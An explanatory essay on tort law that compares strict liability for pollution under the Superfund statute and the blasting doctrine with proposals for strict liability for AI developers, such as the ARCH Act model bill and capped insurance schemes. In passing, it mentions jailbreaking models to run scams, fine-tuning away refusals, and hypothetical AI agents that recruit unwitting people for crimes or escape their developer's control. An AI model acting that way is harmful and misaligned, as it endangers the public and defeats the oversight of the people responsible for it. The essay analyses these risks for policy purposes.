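# How AI harms differ from pollution releases under strict liability

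## How the law makes polluters pay without proof of fault

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. In the United States it applies to a few kinds of dangerous work, such as blasting, and, since 1980, to the cleanup of hazardous waste sites. Several legal scholars and campaigners now want a similar rule for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. If a system caused serious harm, its maker would pay, and the victim would not have to prove that the maker was at fault.

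Pollution is an obvious but imperfect comparison, because a chemical plant and an AI company can both profit from an activity while strangers carry part of the risk. Spilled solvent is in the ground at a site an inspector can visit, while harm from an AI system often depends on how someone chose to use it, and anyone who holds a copy of the system can make another. Most people who write about AI liability argue over strict liability in general and seldom discuss the pollution statutes. There is no settled literature comparing AI harms with particular clauses of those statutes, so such comparisons are usually inferences from the wording of the clause.

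### One cracked wall, two rules

Suppose a contractor dynamites rock for a new road and the foundation of a nearby house cracks. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the contractor is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The householder therefore has to show that the contractor did something a careful blaster would not have done, such as setting too large a charge. If the contractor did everything right, the householder pays for the repair. Under strict liability, the householder needs to show only that the blast cracked the foundation.

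Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, points to a test for reasonable care that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if B is less than P times L. Suppose a contractor's blast has a one in a hundred chance of doing $1 million of damage, so that P times L is $10,000. A contractor who skips a $5,000 precaution that would have removed the danger is negligent. If the precaution costs $20,000, skipping it is reasonable, and a neighbour whose property is damaged recovers nothing. Under strict liability the contractor pays for the damage in both cases. When damages are owed, the amount is in principle the same under either rule, enough to compensate the victim.

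Strict liability still requires proof that the defendant's activity caused the harm. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, a blasting case reproduced on Open Casebook, the court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities but sent the case back to the lower court because the parties still disputed whether the blasting had damaged the Dyers' property.

### When courts apply the stricter rule

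Negligence is the default in American courts. The main exception here is the abnormally dangerous activity, one that courts hold to strict liability because care cannot remove its serious risk. Many courts decide what belongs in that category with section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts (1977). A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, compiles. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Section 520 directs a court to weigh six factors:

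- (a) whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm to other people or their property;
- (b) whether the harm, if it comes, is likely to be great;
- (c) whether the risk remains even when people take reasonable care;
- (d) how far the activity falls outside common usage;
- (e) whether it is unsuited to the place where it goes on;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

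No single factor decides whether strict liability applies. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a concurring judge wrote that high risk and grave harm cannot justify strict liability on their own. He cited the Restatement's commentary for the view that even the first three factors together are not the whole test. Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a blasting company's truck backs into a fence, for example, the fence's owner must prove negligence.

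Finding an activity abnormally dangerous does not ban it. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991), the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Virginia borrowed an older formula, under which the law tolerates the activity but the company must "pay its way" by insuring the public against the injury it causes.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a chemical spill case that Sykes retells at length, is the clearest example of how the six factors work in practice. In January 1979 a railway tank car began to leak acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, at a rail yard in the Chicago suburbs. Four thousand gallons escaped, and about 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. The state ordered the railroad that ran the yard to clean up the spill, which cost just under $1 million. The railroad sued Cyanamid, which had made the chemical, leased the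 car and filled it.

The trial court applied strict liability. It put most weight on factor (e), since the yard adjoined a residential area. On factor (d), Cyanamid pointed out that companies ship the chemical almost every day, and the court answered that common usage depends on how many people take part in an activity, not on how often it happens. Very few people ship 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile. (The choice of yardstick would matter for AI too, where a handful of firms train the largest models and a great many people use them.)

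The appeals court reversed in 1990. Judge Richard Posner started from factor (c). He reasoned that if care can prevent an accident, liability for negligence gives firms enough reason to take care, and strict liability is unnecessary. Strict liability is meant for accidents that care cannot prevent but that a firm could avoid by moving, changing or reducing the activity. His example was an old case about a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden. No balloonist of the day could steer well enough to avoid that, however careful he was, but he could have flown somewhere emptier. The tank car leak, by contrast, resulted from someone's carelessness, and a well-maintained car rarely spills, so Posner considered negligence liability sufficient. Sending the chemical around Chicago would be difficult because the rail network has its hubs in cities, and a longer route on worse track could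 make an accident more likely.

Sykes thinks the result is sensible but the Restatement's criteria are doubtful. That seems fair, because two courts applied the same six factors to the same facts and reached opposite conclusions.

The Third Restatement cuts the list to two conditions. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage (text from Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials). *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (Simmons 2009) documents that the test dropped value to the community, at least as a direct factor. Shavell (2024) accepts the first condition but criticizes the second, which exempts hunting, construction and the piping of natural gas however dangerous they are. He traces it to the drafters of the first Restatement, who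 in his view appear to have made it up.

### The Superfund law, step by step

For waste sites, Congress chose a rule that does not require this weighing. In the late 1970s, the discovery of badly contaminated places such as Love Canal in New York raised the question of who should clean them up. Environmental laws at the time regulated sources of pollution but had not settled who was responsible for contamination already in the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* gives this as the background to the 1980 statute of the same name, known as CERCLA and more commonly as Superfund, after the fund it created. The statute's principle is that the polluter pays. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site and bill the responsible parties, or it can order them to do the work.

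Liability requires a **hazardous substance**. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, defines the term mostly by referring to lists made under other laws or by the EPA, such as those of toxic water pollutants and hazardous air pollutants. The definition excludes petroleum and natural gas. A court therefore checks whether the definition covers a substance, rather than judging how dangerous it is by the standards of section 520.

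The substance has to be at a **facility**, which includes buildings, pipes, pits, ponds, landfills and vehicles, as well as any site where a hazardous substance has "come to be located". The one notable exception is consumer products in consumer use, so a can of paint thinner in a household cupboard does not make the house a facility.

The law also requires a **release** into the environment, such as spilling, leaking, pouring or dumping. Abandoning a closed barrel counts. The definition excludes vehicle exhaust, the normal spreading of fertiliser, and exposures confined to a workplace where the worker can claim against the employer. A threatened release is enough if someone has had to spend money responding to it. Other law covers releases that comply with certain federal permits.

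Then the statute names who pays. There are four classes of liable parties:

- the current owner and operator of the facility;
- anyone who owned or operated it when the disposal took place;
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of the substance there, typically the firm that generated the waste;
- any transporter who took the waste to a site the transporter had selected.

A bank that holds a mortgage on the land but stays out of its management is not liable as an owner. A party in one of the four liable classes cannot transfer its liability by private contract, although under the U.S. Code the party may arrange for someone else to insure or reimburse it.

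CERCLA does not use the words "strict liability". It borrows its standard of liability from a section of the Clean Water Act that courts had already read as strict, and courts have read CERCLA the same way ever since. According to EPA's *Superfund Liability*, a firm cannot escape liability by saying that it took care or followed industry standards. The government also has a lighter burden in proving whose waste it was.

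The law allows few **defences**. A party avoids liability if it proves that the release and the damage were caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, or the act of an unrelated third party whose foreseeable conduct it had taken precautions against. The defence fails if anything else contributed to the release or the damage.

Liability is also **retroactive**, so a firm can owe money for waste it dumped in 1965, even if dumping it was lawful then. And it is **joint and several**, which means the government can make any one of several responsible parties pay the whole sum. Both the House and Senate bills contained that phrase, but the sponsors of the final compromise removed it and left the courts to supply the rule from the common law. Under the common law, liability depends on whether the harm is divisible. EPA's *What kind of liability is there for polluters under Superfund?* explains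 that a defendant who can show which part of the harm it caused pays for that part only. If the wastes have mixed and nobody can separate them, each party is liable for everything.

### A buyer who had dumped nothing

*State of New York v. Shore Realty Corp* (1985), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, shows how far the first of the four classes reaches. Donald LeoGrande set up a company, Shore Realty, to buy a 3.2-acre peninsula on Hempstead Harbor and build condominiums there. The land held some 700,000 gallons of hazardous chemicals, most of them in five large, decaying tanks. Neither he nor the company had produced the chemicals or brought them there.

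Before Shore bought the site, a consultant warned it that the land would be a "potential time bomb" if the tenants, who were running an illegal waste storage business, left their chemicals behind. The consultant estimated that cleanup and monitoring would cost between $650,000 and more than $1 million. Shore asked the state to waive its liability as landowner. The state refused, and Shore bought the land anyway in October 1983. By the time it evicted the tenants in January 1984, they had added nearly 90,000 gallons of chemicals. New York sued the next month, seeking, among other things, the cost of inspecting the site and supervising the removal of leaking drums.

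Shore mainly argued that it had caused nothing. The Second Circuit answered that the statute makes the current owner liable "without regard to causation". It gave several reasons. Congress limited the second class to people who owned a site "at the time of disposal" but put no such limit on the first. The listed defences concern causation, so they would be pointless if the government already had to prove it. An early House bill covered only those who "caused or contributed to" a release, and the final act dropped those words. The strongest reason may be the practical one, that owners of contaminated sites would stop dumping and sell if a sale ended liability.

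The Superfund law (CERCLA) goes further than ordinary strict liability because it holds current owners liable without proof of either fault or cause. The judges noted in a footnote that a rule can dispense with fault and still require proof of cause, as the rule for blasting does. MacAyeal (2000), in *The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. Under the old law of very dangerous activities, he writes, a defendant was liable for the harm a dangerous thing did because he owned, ran or used it. CERCLA treats the facility as the dangerous thing. Some courts have instead asked what each defendant did, which MacAyeal regards as a mistake.

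Shore's third-party defence failed because it had known about the tenants and could foresee that they would keep dumping. The court also held LeoGrande personally liable, since he ran the site. It could not order a cleanup under CERCLA, which does not give states that remedy, but it upheld the cleanup order under New York's law of public nuisance. It also remarked that leaving that much waste in corroding tanks was itself an abnormally dangerous activity.

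The same reading would have made even a buyer who knew nothing of the contamination liable, but Congress has since softened the rule. A buyer can now avoid liability if they made proper inquiries before the purchase, found no sign of contamination and then took reasonable steps to contain any that was discovered later. Courts have also found some owners not liable. In *New York v. Lashins Arcade Co* (1996), the Second Circuit ruled that the current owner of a shopping centre was not liable for a groundwater cleanup.

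### What the statute pays for, and what it leaves out

This liability is severe, but it is limited to three things. The first is response costs, which are the costs of investigating, containing and cleaning up a release. They cover short-term work such as fencing a site, evacuating people or supplying clean water, and long-term work such as digging out soil, treating groundwater or, in the worst cases, permanently relocating residents. The second is damages for injury to natural resources (land, water, fish, wildlife) that a government or tribe owns, manages or holds in trust. Only public trustees can claim these damages, and they must spend the money on restoring or replacing the injured resources. The third is the cost of certain public health studies.

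Liability for response costs extends to releases before 1980, but there is no liability for damage to natural resources if the release and the damage both happened wholly before 11 December 1980. For most facilities, the statute caps natural resource damages at $50 million per release and does not cap response costs. The $50 million cap does not apply if the cause was wilful misconduct or a knowing breach of safety rules.

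The statute does not compensate people for injuries, because it defines "damages" as damages for natural resources only. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA)* (2021) lists product liability, personal injury, damage to private property, health effects and medical costs as excluded. If a family's well lies downhill from a leaking tank, Superfund money can pay for clean water. But if one of them has developed cancer, CERCLA does not cover the treatment, the lost wages or the death. To recover those losses, the family has to bring a toxic tort claim, a private suit for injury from exposure to a harmful substance, normally under state law. They must prove that the chemical reached them and caused the illness, and CERCLA's four classes of liable parties do not help them prove either.

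Superfund imposes liability without fault, and sometimes without causation, for cleanup costs, which a government usually claims. The harms people fear from AI are mostly losses to particular people and firms, such as a death, a fraud or a hospital network that stops working. The statute would treat these losses like a family's illness from pollution, which its liability rules don't cover.

### Three firms and a $30 million bill

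A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. Over twenty years, a paint maker, an electronics plant and a chain of dry cleaners send drums of used cleaning solvent to the same dump. The paint maker sends 50 per cent of the solvent, the electronics plant 40 per cent and the dry cleaners 10 per cent. The drums rust, the solvent from all three mixes in the groundwater, and the cleanup costs $30 million. By then the paint maker and the electronics plant are bankrupt, and the owner of the dump cannot be found.

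The EPA sues the dry cleaners, who belong to the third class because they arranged for disposal. They followed the normal practice of their trade, but that is no defence. Their share by volume would be $3 million. Because the solvent has mixed, however, they cannot show which part of the damage they caused, so they owe the full $30 million. The statute lets them seek a contribution from the other two firms, but those firms have no money to pay it.

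The dry cleaners would owe much less if either of two facts were different. If the paint maker were still in business, a court would divide the bill on whatever grounds it found fair. Based on volume alone, the paint maker would owe $25 million and the dry cleaners $5 million. If the paint maker were out of business but the dry cleaners could prove that their drums lay in a separate corner and contaminated a separate patch of ground, which costs $2 million to clean, they would owe only that amount. The other $28 million would become what officials call an orphan share, a cost covered by public money because nobody who owes it can pay.

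The law puts the cost of the two bankruptcies on firms that had some part in the pollution, rather than on taxpayers who had none. This looks harsh to the dry cleaners, though Congress and the EPA have both allowed easier settlements for small contributors and for firms that cannot afford their share. The $30 million does not include a neighbour's $1 million in medical bills.

### The AI terms

The Superfund statute does not currently govern AI because software is on none of its lists, so any lessons for AI must be drawn by analogy. The parties and objects involved in AI also have different names from those in the statute.

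An AI **model** is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called **weights**, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The firm that trains the model is the **developer**. A **deployer** is a firm, sometimes the same one, that builds the model into its own product or work, such as a bank that uses it in a customer help line.

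With a **hosted model**, users send their requests to the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can log what people do, change the model or block a user. With an **open-weight model**, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines, and the developer can't shut those copies down. **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or change how it behaves. For example, a hospital might use it to teach a model the format of its records, or someone might use it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

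An **agent** is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run code, send messages or buy things, often with nobody approving each step. A chatbot might explain how to book a flight, but an agent books it, and if it books the wrong one, the user may find out only when the charge appears.

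## The case for strict liability for AI developers

A company that releases a powerful AI model collects the revenue, while strangers bear part of the risk. If the model helps a terrorist group build a biological weapon, most of the people killed will never have been the company's customers. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also works on climate policy, treats this externality as the central problem of AI policy in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He thinks strict liability would make AI developers pay for it.

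### Why care may not be enough

Negligence law already makes careless developers pay, so it could in principle serve the same purpose, but courts ask a narrow question about care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the developer did the usual testing, but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all.

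Suppose a developer does all the standard safety training and pays people to attack the model in search of weaknesses. Someone then jailbreaks the model (gets around its safeguards) and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. It is debatable whether the developer would escape liability if its engineers knew this, since a jury might well call such a release careless.

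Weil's stronger argument is that if nobody yet knows how to make AI systems dependable, a firm can follow every known practice and still release something dangerous. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about a proposed AI safety law, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepted that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the catastrophe. In the same letter, Anthropic described best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research".

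Strict liability can change both whether a developer researches new safeguards and whether it releases a model. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to earn $15 million from releasing a model. It has taken every standard precaution, but there is still a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident, so the expected harm is $10 million. A $3 million research project would produce a new safeguard that halves the risk. Under negligence, the developer has no financial reason to fund the research, because a court is unlikely to fault it for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented. It releases the model and keeps the $15 million. Under strict liability, it expects to keep $5 million if it releases the model as it is and $7 million if it does the research first. It therefore funds the research. If the model would earn only $6 million, the developer would expect to lose money either way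 and would not release it.

The calculation leaves out benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, and defenders of negligence criticize it for this. It also assumes that the developer can pay $1 billion. For losses too big to pay, Weil would add punitive damages after near misses and compulsory insurance.

He also argues that developers know far more about their models than regulators do, and that expecting to pay for accidents gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in such a technical field, though they would still have to decide what caused the harm.

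The case for strict liability depends on a serious risk remaining after a developer has taken care. Judge Posner rejected strict liability for the leaking tank car because a well-maintained car rarely leaks. If developers learned to build reliable safeguards, his reasoning would favour negligence for AI as well. Weil comes close to conceding this when he writes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on ways to prevent misuse. Weil's case is therefore strongest for the newest models, which their makers understand least.

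### Leaking drums or chimney smoke

Weil prefers a tax to liability for greenhouse gases, because economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide, but it is extremely hard to trace a particular flood to a particular chimney. With AI, he expects it to be hard to estimate, and therefore to tax, the risk that a developer's decision adds, but he thinks investigators are more likely to be able to trace harm to a particular system and the firms behind it. By that reasoning, AI is more like leaking drums than greenhouse gases, although he admits that the tracing will be imperfect.

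Earlier comparisons with pollution concerned more diffuse harms. Balkin (2016), in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, used the term "algorithmic nuisance" for businesses' use of computing power in ways that make the public bear the harm from their activities. A lender's scoring program might, for example, shut a whole neighbourhood out of cheap credit without anyone intending it. Balkin thinks such harm is more like pollution that society has no good reason to accept than deliberate discrimination. Because the program has no intentions, good or bad, he argues that the law should deal with the organisation that runs it.

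According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, people may also start to arrange their lives to satisfy the algorithm. Balkin's remedy, according to the review, is to make the businesses bear the costs they shift onto others. This is close to Weil's principle but softer than strict liability, because someone still has to decide which costs are unjustified.

In *Data Pollution*, Ben Shahar (2018) compared personal data to pollution. A prominent example of what he calls a data emission is the breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which thieves took the financial dossiers of 143 million consumers. The breach resembles a Superfund release more than a biased credit score does, because an identifiable company held something harmful and it escaped.

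The most literal comparison comes from criminal law. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines AI agents that hire people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. The people may not know they are part of a crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the developer did not intend the crime. Krook examines 20 combinations of party and scenario under UK law and finds clear liability in only one.

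Among other reforms, Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents endanger society at large. He models them on chemical manufacturing, where a firm can be guilty if its chemicals get into the air or a river, whatever it intended. The AI equivalent of a leak is an agent that escapes its developer's control. Because these would be crimes, a conviction would punish the developer but not necessarily compensate anyone. Krook has doubts about how much the offences would achieve, since people can still jailbreak models after more than twenty years of research into such attacks, and developers are arguably trying hard already. This is a problem for an offence meant to encourage vigilance. It matters less for a rule like Weil's, which can lead a firm to postpone a release even when it has no further precautions to take.

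### A hospital algorithm under section 520

Weil asks courts to treat advanced AI like dynamite or a pet tiger. Whether existing doctrine would let them depends largely on the six factors in section 520 of the Second Restatement. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson (2024) applies these factors one by one to software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra nursing and more appointments, rather than to a chatbot or an agent.

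In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that software that selected patients with the highest predicted costs passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. This happened because Black patients had spent less on health care in the past, partly due to having less access to it. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own records of nearly 3.7 million patients.

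The first two factors fit well. The risk of some harm, factor (a), is high because patients whom the software passes over miss care that might keep them alive. The harm is also likely to be great, factor (b), since hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year in the United States. Henson's count of the victims is less convincing. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, the measured bias fell by 84 per cent. She treats the remaining 16 per cent of the bias as though it were 16 per cent of the Black Americans whom such tools assess, and so counts almost four million people as harmed.

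She relies on the same experiment for factor (c), whether the risk remains even when people take reasonable care. She counts the factor as met because some bias remained after the fix, fixing one bias may introduce another that nobody has noticed, and doctors, who never see the underlying data, cannot correct the results. But if changing what the software predicts removed 84 per cent of the problem, the experiment looks more like evidence that care works. Henson partly concedes this later in the article. A court might find the harm foreseeable, she writes, because using cost as a stand-in for need has predictable problems, and foreseeable harms may suit negligence better.

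Common usage, factor (d), fits poorly because hospitals across the country use such software. Henson replies that people cannot have accepted a risk they don't know about. She cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 30 per cent of Americans could identify all six everyday uses of AI that it asked about. She also tells the story of Dolores Millam, who needed surgery for a broken leg. Millam's doctor told her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks, but an algorithm predicted that she would need only fifteen days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying soon after that. Without a lawsuit, Millam would never have known that an algorithm was involved.

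Factor (e), whether the activity is unsuited to its place, fits hospital software worst, because such software belongs in a hospital. Henson suggests only that the software might do more damage in a hospital where most patients are Black. On factor (f), value to the community, she expects a court to find that the software's value outweighs its dangers, but suggests the opposite at the end of the same paragraph.

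Henson concludes that three of the six factors are met, namely (a), (b) and (c). For AI cases, she would drop common usage and place and add a new factor: whether the harm was impossible to foresee even with reasonable care. She has in mind results like those of Gichoya and colleagues, who found that software trained on medical images could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, though the researchers could not work out how. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, Henson would treat the new factor as almost decisive.

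Henson would make AI developers pay for harm because nobody foresaw it, which is at odds with the usual doctrine. The Third Restatement requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk, and Weil also describes strict liability as covering foreseeable harm. Blasters, for example, pay because everyone knows that rock flies, even if nobody can predict whose window it will break. Henson's position is compatible with the doctrine if developers need only have foreseen serious harm of some kind, rather than the particular harm that occurred. Developers could hardly deny foreseeing that, since, as Weil points out, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

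On common usage, the case for strict liability would probably be stronger for a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable, than for the hospital software if the court looked at training rather than use. The case would be no stronger on place, because a model is as dangerous on a server in the desert as on one in Chicago. Henson also limits her argument to harm to people, land and personal property, so it would not help someone who lost their savings to an AI-run scam.

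### The ARCH Act beside the Superfund law

A legislature can avoid the six factors by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) takes this approach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote it as a model bill for US states, so it has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute, gives the institute's reasons for strict liability and compares frontier AI with blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. One reason is that the public can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. This is a weak argument for strict liability, because a firm that fails to take reasonable care is already liable for negligence. A better reason is that developers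 make their design and safety decisions in private, so a victim may be unable to prove even serious carelessness.

The bill never mentions the Superfund law, so the following comparison is an inference from the wording of the two.

| | ARCH Act | Superfund law |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers liability | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | A release or threatened release of a hazardous substance that makes someone spend money on a response |
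| What counts as dangerous | A model with general abilities that is capable of harm on that scale | A substance on one of the official lists |
| Who pays | Frontier developers in the "chain of development" | Current owners and operators, those at the time of disposal, arrangers and some transporters |
| How they share the bill | Joint and several liability, then contribution according to each developer's part in causing the harm | Joint and several liability if nobody can divide the harm, then contribution on grounds the court finds fair |
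| Who is exempt | Deployers, resellers, cloud hosts, ordinary users, universities, passive investors and lenders | Some innocent buyers, and lenders that stay out of management |
| Whether a contract can move the cost | A clause that makes someone else indemnify the developer is void | Liability stays where it is, but someone else may insure or reimburse the liable party |
| Which losses it covers | Death, injury, property damage and disruption | Response costs, damage to natural resources and some health studies |

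The ARCH Act's main advantage for victims is that it covers personal losses, which Superfund leaves out. Much of that advantage is lost because the Act imposes no strict liability until a catastrophe has happened, whereas officials can use Superfund when a drum is about to leak. If a model's failure kills fewer than 100 people and does little other damage, their families have to rely on ordinary law. Separate deaths count toward the 100 if one developer's models cause them within twelve months, so the bill covers harm that builds up slowly as well as sudden disasters.

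To count as a frontier developer under the bill, a firm must, among other things, have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. The drafters put that number in square brackets, presumably so that each state can choose its own. The threshold applies to the firm, so a developer that has crossed it once would also be liable for a smaller model, provided that the model has general abilities and could cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the law more narrowly, as covering only models trained above the threshold. A firm that has always stayed below the threshold would not be liable under the Act, even if its model killed many people. Regulators list a chemical because of what it can do to people or the environment, and computing power is a much less direct sign of danger.

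The chain of development works much like the solvent dump. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second retrains it for engineering work, and a start-up sells the result to electricity companies. The model causes a blackout that does $2 billion of damage. A court puts 30 per cent of the responsibility on the first developer and 70 per cent on the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first has to pay the whole $2 billion.

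The start-up owes nothing under the ARCH Act, even if it installed the model badly, although victims could still sue it under other laws. A rule written like Superfund's would probably catch it, because that statute reaches whoever was operating the site at the time. The Future of Life Institute exempts such firms because they have little ability to test the underlying model or make it safer. But the exemption would also protect a small firm that deliberately removed a model's safeguards, as long as it was independent of the frontier developers and had never done a training run above the threshold. (A separate clause deals with developers that release their weights.)

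The bill has no equivalent of Superfund's few defences. It also bars developers from arguing that the model acted on its own or in a way nobody expected. Victims must still show that the model caused the harm, and a developer whose contribution was too remote is not liable.

The ARCH Act's indemnity clause may go further than its drafters meant. It is intended to stop developers from using contracts to pass liability to their business customers, as they often do. But it voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act, and an ordinary liability insurance policy does exactly that. A court might well read the clause narrowly, but the Superfund law avoids the problem by expressly allowing insurance. Insurance would matter a great deal because the ARCH Act does not cap the damages a developer might owe.

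### A cap, and one party to sue

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of strict liability that insurers could accept, based on the rules for nuclear power. The law would cap the developer's liability and make it exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. It would apply to what he calls a Critical AI Occurrence, an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance for these events.

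Trout argues that a liability cap would not be a gift to the industry, because bankruptcy already limits what any firm pays. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $150 billion of harm. If its liability is unlimited but it has no insurance, the victims get at most $50 billion, and the developer has no financial reason to worry about the other $100 billion. If the law instead caps liability at $200 billion and requires the developer to insure up to that amount, the victims could recover everything, and the premium would reflect the whole risk. Without a cap, Trout argues, insurers would face losses of unknown size and charge more than developers could reasonably pay. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would simply do less.

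Insurers can offer a larger policy when only one party can be held liable. Suppose insurers can commit $10 billion in total to AI catastrophes. If victims of one disaster could sue the developer, a cloud company and three deployers, the insurers might have to pay on five policies at once, so they could safely offer only $2 billion of cover on each. If victims could sue only the developer, insurers could put the full $10 billion into its policy, and there would be less to litigate. The ARCH Act only partly concentrates liability in this way, because it can make several developers liable together and still allows other lawsuits against deployers.

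Another of Trout's reasons for making insurance compulsory is that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because they move ahead while others hesitate. A premium turns a remote and uncertain loss into a definite cost that even an overconfident firm has to pay. He also expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, as they do for nuclear plants.

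The nuclear rules come from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it after an industry spokesman warned that private companies would have to leave the field unless the law limited their liability. Henson, who wants a similar scheme for AI, writes that each operator buys $500 million of private insurance per reactor. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays into a shared pool, up to $131 million per reactor. She puts the total cover at more than $13 billion. The $131 million figure comes from a 2022 Nuclear Regulatory Commission fact sheet, and the charge is higher now because the law adjusts it for inflation.

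After a serious nuclear accident, the operator must give up its usual defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses and how large those losses were. The operator pays even if a supplier would have been liable under ordinary law. The costliest accident so far, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost $71 million in claims and litigation, and insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. That counts in the scheme's favour, but no accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, so the shared pool remains untested.

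Pollution statutes have much lower caps, such as Superfund's $50 million for natural resource damage at most facilities. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for a spill from an offshore platform must pay the full cost of removing the oil, plus damages up to a cap, which Congress set at $75 million and regulators have since raised for inflation. The cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. Both statutes leave cleanup costs at such facilities uncapped and limit the payment for other damage. Copying them would greatly favor AI developers, because most of the cost of AI harm is likely to come from damage rather than cleanup.

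Weil rejects the nuclear model of capped liability. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but he wants liability to make developers take the worst outcomes seriously, and a cap would let them ignore any harm above it. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the risk in other ways, while nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe.

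Trout can reply that unlimited damages are an empty threat to a firm that would go bankrupt first. But this works only if the cap is well above what developers could pay themselves and someone can supply the insurance. Politics may keep the cap low. When Congress chose the original nuclear figure, it wanted a number that would not, in Senator Clinton Anderson's words, frighten "the country or the Congress to death".

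A shared pool would be harder to fund for AI because far fewer firms could split the cost. Henson's figures imply that about 95 reactors contribute to the nuclear pool. If five AI developers funded a pool of the same size, roughly $12.5 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion after a disaster. For a $200 billion pool, each would owe $40 billion. Trout accepts that some losses are too large for any private insurer and expects the government to cover them, which would put part of the cost back on the public.

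## The case for keeping negligence

Weil's case for strict liability starts from the fact that other people bear some of the costs of AI developers' work. Other people also receive many of the benefits, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence mainly on this ground in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He accepts that advanced AI could do enormous damage, but objects that strict liability makes developers pay for the damage without compensating them for the benefits to others.

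### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

Externalised benefits are gains from an activity that go to people who do not pay the firm for them. If a chatbot helps a doctor recognise a rare disease, the patient gains far more than the developer earns from the doctor's subscription. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm its model does but earn only part of the value it creates, so it would hold back some uses that do more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can count the benefits to everyone when it decides whether the risk was reasonable.

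Any useful business creates some benefits it isn't paid for. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers create unusually many of these, because a large model is a general-purpose technology like the computer or the internet.

Strict liability can suppress useful products whose earnings don't reflect their full benefit to the public. An English judge wrote in 1880 that a dangerous machine that does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does is "mischievous to the public" and that the law should suppress it. This reasoning holds only if a machine's earnings are a fair measure of its worth. Vaccines are worth more than they earn because they also protect people who never bought them. Ramakrishnan thinks it likely that lawsuits, including strict liability claims, have driven some vaccines off the market or cut their production. Legislators eventually shielded the manufacturers, and vaccine research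 picked up again.

The choice of rule can also affect which customers a developer sells to. Some users of a consumer chatbot are mentally ill, so under strict liability, selling to consumers brings more liability than selling an equally profitable service to businesses. Ramakrishnan admits that negligence has the same effect, but he expects it to be weaker.

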